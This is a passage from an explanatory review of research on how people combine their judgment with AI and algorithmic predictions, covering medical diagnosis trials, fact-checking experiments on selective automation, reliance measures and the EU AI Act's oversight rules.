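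Physicians earned points for the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the findings that supported or contradicted each alternative, and sensible next steps. A model that writes everything out may earn points that a hurried doctor misses. The model's score when working alone also comes from only three runs through the cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand.

The gap was even wider among people without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked what condition they might have and what kind of care they needed. Some could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group could use anything they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the National Health Service website. When given the full descriptions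 directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The chatbots chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time on average, but people using them did no better than the control group.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, well below 95%, partly because users left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. About half of the users whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only a third of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, barely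 better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

All these systems are now old. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT 3.5 are older still. Better models would presumably ask more of the right questions, which could reduce the losses in conversation, but they would not necessarily make people better at recognising good advice.

### Trials in which people gained

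Newer trials have found larger benefits, though humans and algorithms together usually do not outperform the better of the two alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses for each difficult case. Doctors without the model included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time, while those who saw its suggestions did so 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone included it 77.1% of the time.

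Doctors in the assisted group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they corrected 85 of these. Only one of their 69 correct first answers became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. By these counts, someone who always recognised the right answer when either the doctor or GPT-5 had it would have been right about 90% of the time. The doctors fell short of that almost entirely because they rejected good advice.

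Doctors in the assisted group got 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% for doctors who expected no help. The difference may be due to chance, or the assisted doctors may have put less thought into answers they knew they could revise. The trial did not test the second explanation, though, and the two groups took about the same time to finish.

An earlier model could also help when researchers changed how doctors used it. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tried to fix the failure in Goh and colleagues' study by using a version of GPT-4 customised for joint diagnosis. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors using this version scored 85% or 82%, depending on the procedure, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone.

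The table shows how much of the performance gap between people alone and the AI alone each group closed. The tasks and scores differ, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Trial | AI system | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Simulated advice | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.667 | 0% |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
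| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

GPT-4 also helped with a different kind of question in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, where 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases. According to a 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, their scores rose by 6.5 percentage points with the model. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so here, at least, they did not use the AI to save effort.

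The cardiology trial in O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, comes closest to the conditions in which theory predicts a large benefit. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 past patients who might have had an inherited heart disease. Each patient had one assessment by a cardiologist using AMIE, an experimental Google system, and one by a cardiologist without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments were made with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

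AMIE could draw on more knowledge of rare diseases than the cardiologists had, but it received only written reports, while they could also look at the original scans and traces. In one case AMIE flagged two measurements of a patient's heart function as contradictory. The cardiologist checked the records and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests. The cardiologists could also question AMIE, which corrected some of its errors when challenged. The trial did not compare cardiologists using AMIE with AMIE alone, so it is evidence of augmentation only, and with nine participants it can't show how cardiologists in general would fare.

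An algorithm also improved breast screening in Sweden's much larger MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women. The algorithm gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to see. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores and one read the rest, whereas standard screening uses two readers for every mammogram. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common than under standard screening. Because the algorithm changed how many radiologists read each mammogram as well as what they saw, these gains do not show that an individual radiologist correctly combines a prediction with her own reading.

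Better decisions on paper do not always lead to better outcomes for patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment for clinic and practitioner, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

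Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the assisted notes. But there was no detectable change in the correct use of antibiotics or in how practitioners managed high blood pressure. The experts also examined 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But practitioners followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the practitioner's response was justified in only 28.4%.

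### Prompts, practice and pay

Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had got less out of GPT-4 because they prompted it badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test this or any of their other proposed explanations. Bean and colleagues' transcripts partly support the prompting explanation, since users often left out symptoms that the chatbot needed. But the kidney doctors did not have to write prompts. They saw a suggestion for every case and still rejected half of the suggestions that would have corrected them. Jacobs and colleagues' clinicians also received ready-made recommendations.

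In most of these trials, the prompt given to "the AI alone" relied on someone who had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. A member of the public with a headache has no such summary. The 94.9% that the chatbots achieved alone is a fair measure of what they could do with a complete description, but a hospital could not get that result by removing the user.

Lack of practice is a more general explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people completed about 30 cases in one session, without practicing first or learning the right answers. Participants found out how their cases turned out in only ten of the studies. In those ten, the human–AI combination did slightly better than the better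 performer of the two alone (0.12), while in the others it fell short by 0.17. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice, with the combination ahead by 0.30 when people got feedback and behind by 0.31 when they didn't.

Berger and colleagues argue that people can learn from an explanation only if they find out whether the advice was right. This is plausible, but none of the ten studies varied feedback at random, so something else about them may account for the difference. Green and Chen did vary it at random, and feedback made predictions worse in their experiments. The kind of feedback may explain the disagreement, because the correct label for a photograph shows directly who was right, while one defendant's behaviour is weak evidence of whether a risk estimate was right. Berger and colleagues expect noisy or delayed feedback to hinder learning, and courts and child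 protection agencies rarely get feedback that is clear and prompt.

Weak incentives probably matter less. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, and the kidney doctors received nothing, so some of them may not have tried hard. But the chance of a bonus did not make the radiologists in the earlier experiment more accurate, and the Kenyan practitioners did not follow good advice about patients sitting in front of them.

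People may also hold back because they don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a rational forecaster who will use an AI system only if doing so is sure not to make her worse off, however good or bad the system turns out to be within the range she considers possible. She can see how its forecasts compare with her own but not how closely they track the truth. Let δ be the lowest covariance with the truth that she thinks its forecasts could have, and γ the highest covariance between its errors and hers. When the loss is squared error, a rule for using the AI that guarantees an improvement exists only if

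γ < δ × (share of the variance in her own forecasts that is error).

If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variance in her forecasts is error, γ must be below 0.2. When her errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and any positive δ is enough. When she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, she can be sure of gaining only if the AI forecasts well or she forecasts badly. If she knew exactly how accurate the AI was, almost any new information in its forecasts would help her.

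Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and by language models on real questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Some apparent stubbornness may therefore be reasonable caution. That explanation is less convincing for the kidney trial, where doctors could judge each suggestion against the case and their first answers were usually wrong.

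### Measuring against the best use of the information

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful* (2025) that participants may not be to blame for a poor result if they cannot know how far to trust the advice. As Berger and colleagues summarise the argument, many experiments give participants too little information for even an ideally rational person to identify the correct response, so researchers have no grounds for calling the participants biased.

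Suppose a caseworker sees a warning from an algorithm that is right 80% of the time. As the earlier examples showed, the warning means an 80% risk if half of all reports involve danger, but only 31% if one in ten does. An experimenter who doesn't tell her which rate applies, or let her learn it from experience, cannot say that she overreacted or underreacted. The caseworker also needs to know how the experiment scores each kind of error.

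Jacobs and colleagues' experiment is open to this criticism. To keep clinicians from estimating the algorithm's accuracy, the researchers told them that every recommendation came from a different model. Clinicians could still judge each recommended drug on its merits, but they could not know that two in three recommendations were right. Their failure to reach an accuracy of 0.667 is therefore weak evidence that they weighed the advice badly.

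The headline experiment shows how much can depend on such knowledge. Of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true. A reader who knew this would believe those 15 and the three it called true, disbelieve the rest, and judge 34 of the 40 correctly without knowing anything about politics. A reader who treated "unsure" as a coin toss would get 28 or 29 right on average. A reader who sees only the individual verdicts cannot tell which interpretation of "unsure" is correct.

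The objection applies only to claims about why people fail. Even if it is correct, the clinicians chose no better with the advice, and a hospital considering such a system would want to know that. Doctors outside the laboratory often don't know how accurate their software is either.

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman proposed a remedy in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They compare people with the best possible combination described in the first section, instead of with the AI alone. They then divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

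Suppose a person and an algorithm disagree about 100 cases. In 50, visible signs suggest that the algorithm is reliable, and it is right in 45. In the other 50, the signs suggest that it is unreliable, and it is right in only 15. The best policy is to follow it in the first group and overrule it in the second, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions. Always following it would give 60.

One caseworker follows the algorithm half the time, which is the ideal rate, but picks the cases at random. She gets 50 right, 30 fewer than the ideal 80, entirely because she fails to tell the cases apart. A second caseworker tells them apart perfectly but is so wary that he follows the algorithm only 20 times, always in the first group. He gets 18 + 3 + 35 = 56 right, and loses the other 24 entirely because he follows it too seldom. Their results are similar, so a study that reported only accuracy would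 not distinguish between their problems. Encouraging him to trust the algorithm more would help, but she needs to learn which cases it gets wrong.

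## Ways to divide the decision between person and algorithm

A designer can change which cases people decide and what they see, instead of teaching them to use predictions better. Under selective automation, the algorithm decides some cases and a person decides the rest. A calculation using data from the radiology experiment suggested a split of this kind, but the experiment did not test one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) worked out the best split from one experiment and then tested it in a second.

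### A curve that shows who should decide

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement they saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They could search the web themselves, earned 35 cents for every correct answer, and saw the right answer after each statement.

The algorithm gives each statement a probability x of being true. The researchers calibrated x, so 81% of the statements with x = 81% were true. Somebody who always follows the algorithm answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). V(x) is the share of decisions that people get right when they see x and can also use whatever they know or look up.

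If people correctly combined the algorithm's prediction with their own evidence, V(x) could never be below max(x, 1 − x), because they would depart from the algorithm only when that evidence made the opposite answer more likely. Where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), people would do better by following the algorithm, so the designer can let it decide. People's own knowledge improves the decisions where V(x) is above that level.

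| Algorithm's probability that a statement is true (x) | Right by following the algorithm | Right when people decide, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

On average, people were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 73.3%, but their relative accuracy differed between easy and hard cases. People did worse than the algorithm when x was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between.

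The curve also shows how much to reveal about the cases left to people. Suppose the designer merged statements with predictions of 24% and 81%, in proportions that average 57%, and showed only the average. People would be right about 76% of the time if they saw the separate predictions, but only 64% of the time if they saw the average. If the curve is convex, merging two groups can lower accuracy but never raise it, and the estimated curve was approximately convex. So these participants should see the exact prediction for every statement they judge, unlike Xu's reluctant caseworker, who decided better when the county withheld some flags.

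All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. If half the statements in a group are at 50% and half at 90%, and the designer labels them all "70%", people must be as accurate as they would be if every statement were at 70%. When this assumption holds, one curve is enough to predict the result of any scheme for grouping, hiding or automating cases. The prediction also accounts for what people infer from how the cases are divided. If the algorithm decides the high-confidence cases, people can learn that 57% of the remaining statements are true, and their predicted accuracy on those is V(57%).

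### Five designs put to the test

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five designs. In two designs, the algorithm decided the cases it was confident about. In another, called Stoplight, people saw one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of the exact figure.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |
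| People decide everything, with three-level predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, with exact predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Algorithm decides confident cases, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Algorithm decides confident cases, people decide the rest with predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Selective automation with predictions was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the algorithm alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who decided every case with predictions. Those people were less accurate than the algorithm alone.

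Almost none of this gain came from people and the algorithm working on the same case. Once the algorithm had decided the cases where its predictions were confident, showing people its predictions for the rest raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V(x) is nearly flat in the middle of the range, so it hardly matters whether people know that a probability is 40% or 65%. Showing predictions helped much more when people decided every case, raising accuracy by 3.5 points.

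The curve predicted the broad pattern correctly but was slightly off in two cases. People without predictions did 1.6 points better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also easier for them, which slightly violates the assumption. People who saw every prediction did 1.2 points worse than in the first experiment, perhaps because they had more statements to judge.

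Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated the accuracy of collecting people's own probabilities and combining them statistically with the algorithm's. The best combination they could estimate was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for selective automation, so for this task, simply dividing the cases gave nearly all the benefit of using both sources.

### Too much faith in one's own evidence

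When V(x) is below the algorithm's accuracy, people may be underrating the algorithm or overrating themselves. To find out which, the researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to the prediction and to their own evidence, and how much they should have given to each. Correcting the weight on their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the prediction would have raised it by only 0.1. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

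In Grether's formula, the fact-checkers gave the prediction a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. The radiologists' weights were about 0.3 and 0.9. Both groups favoured their own information, the radiologists mainly by discounting the algorithm and the fact-checkers mainly by exaggerating what they knew. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. This is a guess, since the tasks and methods also differed and the researchers did not register the analysis in advance. If it is right, showing amateurs the algorithm's track record will not help much, because they need to learn how often they themselves are wrong. The fact-checkers remained overconfident even when they saw the right answer after every statement.

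Seeing predictions also made people work a little less. They spent less time, clicked the search link less often and reported using fewer outside sources. Each measure fell by 9% to 11%, and the drop was largest when the algorithm was confident. But the quality of people's own evidence hardly changed. Judgments based on that evidence alone would have been right 0.1 percentage points less often overall, and 2.7 percentage points less often where the algorithm put the probability of truth below 25%. Predictions did discourage enquiry here, but the effect was much too small to justify hiding them.

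### A stronger algorithm leaves people less to add

Because V(x) describes people, the researchers could combine it with the predictions of a newer model without running another experiment. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
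| People decide everything, with predictions | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under selective automation | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but for most of these it would matter little who decided. Collaboration would therefore beat full automation by less than half a point. Requiring people to decide everything would go from being slightly better than the algorithm alone to being more than three points worse.

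The estimate assumes that people would respond to a 50% prediction from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. This may overstate how much people would add, because statements that a much better model still rates near 50% may be obscure or ambiguous, and a web search may not help with them. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or unclear in 12. On the other hand, anyone can look up a fact from Wikipedia. A caseworker who has just spoken to a child's teacher knows something that a better model cannot find online, so the fact-checking figures are a poor guide to how much she could add.

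### Why two good probabilities are not enough

Estimating V(x) took tens of thousands of decisions for which the researchers knew the prediction, the person's answer and the truth. To avoid collecting this data, a county might adopt a fixed rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or using the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that such rules can fail badly even when both the person and the algorithm are perfectly calibrated.

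Suppose a caseworker and an algorithm each assess the same 15 reports.

| Reports | Caseworker's probability of danger | Algorithm's probability of danger | Reports with real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 0 |
| 7 | 70% | 70% | 7 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

The caseworker and the algorithm are both calibrated. Each gives ten reports a 70% chance of danger, and seven of those involve danger. Each gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of those do. With a cutoff of 50%, each makes the right decision in 10 of the 15 cases. Averaging their probabilities gives the right decision in only 7, and so does following whichever is more confident. Someone who knew the outcomes for each combination of predictions would get all 15 right by investigating only when the two agree.

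Peng, Garg and Kleinberg call a rule for combining a person's and an algorithm's predictions reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate of the two, in any possible set of cases. They show that every reliable rule must in effect always follow the same one, except when the other is completely certain. Even 95% certainty is not enough, because this is an average over many cases, and the few errors may all occur where the person and the algorithm disagree.

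The exception suggests a cautious arrangement in which either the person or the algorithm decides and the other overrules only obvious mistakes. To promise more, a designer needs reason to think the person's and the algorithm's errors are independent, or data on how both perform on the same cases. The theorem is about the worst case, so averaging may still work well in practice. But a county cannot choose a good way to divide decisions from separate reports on the accuracy of the algorithm and the caseworkers.

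Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use joint data to find the cases where experts know more. They first group cases that a set of algorithms can barely distinguish, meaning that within each group, every algorithm's predictions have at most a negligible covariance with the outcome. If experts' judgements vary with the outcome within a group, the experts must be contributing something that the algorithms miss. A simple formula fitted to those judgements can then predict the outcome better than every algorithm in the set. The stronger the covariance between judgement and outcome, the larger the guaranteed improvement in squared error.

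Researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms from a public competition. Overall, radiologists were no better than the algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung for the same 148 patients, almost 30% of the total, and radiologists could partly tell which of them had one. Among these patients, one radiologist cleared 43% of those without the condition and missed 16% of those with it.

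Whether a hospital should use her judgement depends on how bad it is to miss a collapsed lung compared with diagnosing one that isn't there. If the two errors are equally bad, her readings reduce errors only if fewer than about 73% of these patients have a collapsed lung. If missing one is much worse, the hospital may do better to treat all 148 patients as positive.

### Keeping person and algorithm apart

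Another approach is to collect the person's and the algorithm's judgments separately, so that neither influences the other. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the algorithm agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the algorithm's answer, breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the algorithm, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

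Let p be a person's accuracy and a the algorithm's, and assume that their errors are independent. The accuracy of the tree is

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the algorithm are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the algorithm is. In each disputed case, the tiebreaker picks the right answer with probability p. If one person receives the algorithm's advice instead, accuracy is

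pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH,

where H is the hit rate, the share of correct contrary advice that she accepts, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of wrong contrary advice that she accepts. The tree needs people who are good at the task itself. Advice needs people who are good at judging advice.

The researchers compared the two methods on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and other subjects. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points when they pooled the data. In 1,000 typical cases, the algorithm contradicts the person correctly in about 210 and wrongly in about 130:

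| | Right among the 210 | Right among the 130 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Tiebreaker | 149 | 61 | 210 |

People with advice mostly kept their first answers. They accepted 34% of correct contrary advice and 20% of wrong contrary advice. Signal detection theory separates two problems here. If z(r) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share r of the area lies, the ability to tell good advice from bad is

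d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and reluctance to take advice is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4, where zero means no ability to tell good advice from bad. A person who accepted 84% of good advice and 16% of bad advice would score about 2. The value of c is about 0.6, and a positive value indicates reluctance to accept advice. These people were too wary overall and also poor at choosing when to be wary, so encouraging them to trust the algorithm would solve only part of the problem. The model correctly predicted which method would perform better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

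The tree did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all about spotting fake hotel reviews. On that task, people alone were right 51% of the time and the algorithm 87%, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance. The tree can also draw on two people while the advice method uses one, an advantage unrelated to independence. A fairer test would add a second person to the advice method too. Tiebreaks were necessary in 22% to 49% of cases, and a busy hospital would have to staff them. Since the researchers simulated the tree from past decisions, nobody yet knows how people would behave when using it.

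Rajpurkar and Topol want to separate AI's work from the radiologist's as well, because radiologists do not know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. According to the radiology society RSNA, their editorial proposes two arrangements besides the division of cases mentioned earlier. In one, AI works first, for example by summarising a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the other, the radiologist reads the image first, and AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. A trauma centre might have AI go first overnight and doctors go first when teaching residents. No trial like the one in fact-checking has tested the proposal yet, and Rajpurkar calls for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, workflow and patients' outcomes.

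### Better advice for a person who must decide

Even when a person has to make every choice, a designer can improve the advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) notes that a recommendation matters only if it changes what somebody does. The paper assumes that a recommendation never makes anyone do the opposite, so in each case a person either complies or does what she would have done without it. The algorithm should be designed to be right in the cases where she complies, even if that makes it less accurate elsewhere.

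They tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people, each of whom decided on 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Someone who made the best possible use of either piece of information alone would decide correctly 76% of the time.

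The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring type E because that type included enough engineers to raise its average. But participants needed little help with engineers. A second algorithm ignored engineers and recommended rejecting type E, which was better advice for the other two jobs. Participants who saw this recommendation could still hire the type E engineers, and usually did.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
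|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Most accurate algorithm, silent in doubtful cases | 78.8% |
| Algorithm that ignores engineers | 81.6% |
| Algorithm that ignores engineers, silent in doubtful cases | 80.1% |

The last three groups did significantly better than both people alone and the algorithm alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense. The conditions were unusually favourable, however. The researchers had invented the private information and knew exactly how it related to the algorithm's information, whereas an employer rarely knows what its managers know. Participants had also passed an initial comprehension test, and they could see the full list of applicants and a description of how the algorithm worked.

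For more realistic conditions, McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on people's mistakes. The employer needs records of decisions that managers made without help and of how the applicants turned out. The algorithm learns where managers tend to go wrong and recommends the opposite choice in those cases. This works if people are more likely to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise be wrong. The kidney doctors described earlier fit that assumption well, since they accepted about half of the suggestions that would correct them and almost none that would mislead them. The assumption holds less well for people who accept 34% of good advice that contradicts their judgment and 20% of bad advice that does. In courts, this training is also harder because the selective labels problem hides judges' mistakes in detaining people.

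A simpler method is to give people less detail. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 loan specialists decide which applications to approve. Some saw the algorithm's exact probability of repayment, and others saw only whether it was above or below a threshold. Those given a 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability and 6 points more accurate than those with no algorithm. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact probability.

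Removing information can improve a decision. Suppose an application has a 55% chance of repayment. A specialist who sees that figure but trusts her own unfavorable impression too much may reject the application. If she learns only that the probability is above 50%, she cannot tell it from applications at 70% or 90%. The average probability in that group is high enough to overcome her doubts, so she approves, which is the right choice on the evidence. The best threshold is approximately the probability at which a person relying on the algorithm alone would change her decision.

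In this experiment, specialists had no useful information beyond the algorithm's, so automating the decision would have done even better than coarse advice. Coarse advice brought their decisions closer to the algorithm's while leaving the choice to a person. The fact-checkers did have useful knowledge, and for them three-level advice worked about as well as exact probabilities. A designer should therefore find out whether people have extra information before hiding detail from them. The right threshold also varies from person to person, and Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that tailoring it to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

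Coarse advice can also direct people's effort. In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025), a person can spend effort reviewing a case before deciding, and she shares liability for errors with the algorithm's provider. In this model, the provider does best by designing advice around the probabilities at which she would start or stop reviewing, instead of preserving every distinction in the score.

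### Who should have the last word

The choice between arrangements should take account of accountability as well as accuracy on past cases. A court can question a doctor about her decision and hold her responsible for it, which it cannot do with an algorithm. Alur and colleagues warn that human decision-makers may be essential for accountability even where their method favours automation. People also need some way to contest a decision. A parent may want to explain that a missed appointment was the clinic's mistake, and an algorithm with no field for that explanation cannot take it into account.

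A split based on last year's cases may also become wrong when conditions change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a new drug reaches a county. V(x) and the method of Alur and colleagues both depend on the future resembling the data. Someone who sees the cases may notice a change before it shows up in the statistics. Full automation makes a wrong split harder to notice because it ends the human decisions that would show where people do better. An agency can reduce the problem by also sending a random sample of automated cases to people.

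Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A 2026 amendment postponed this requirement without changing it (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *the eu ai act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

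Article 14 generally requires only that people be able to intervene, although Xu reads it as requiring a person to make every decision. Some uses of remote biometric identification are an exception, because two people must confirm a match. Selective automation could therefore satisfy Article 14 in other cases if people could monitor the automated decisions and reverse them. Other laws may still prevent it, including the EU's data protection rules, which restrict fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

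Critics of such duties reply that a nominal overseer may protect no one. A clerk who has thirty seconds per case and no information of her own will approve nearly everything. She then takes the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching, while the people affected believe somebody has checked. Berger, Analytis and colleagues describe a related paradox, in which giving people advice before they decide preserves their final say but may erode the skill they need to use it. The tree avoids part of this problem because at least one person has reached each final answer independently.

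Most of the people in these studies rejected too much good advice, and the evidence so far does not show that overseers usually approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Both are failures of oversight. The mid-Atlantic judges freely overruled the points system, and most of them did worse than it did.

How an organisation sets up the overseer's job can affect the quality of decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. An agency could test its own overseers by adding past cases with known outcomes to their normal work and counting how many wrong predictions they catch and how many correct ones they overturn.
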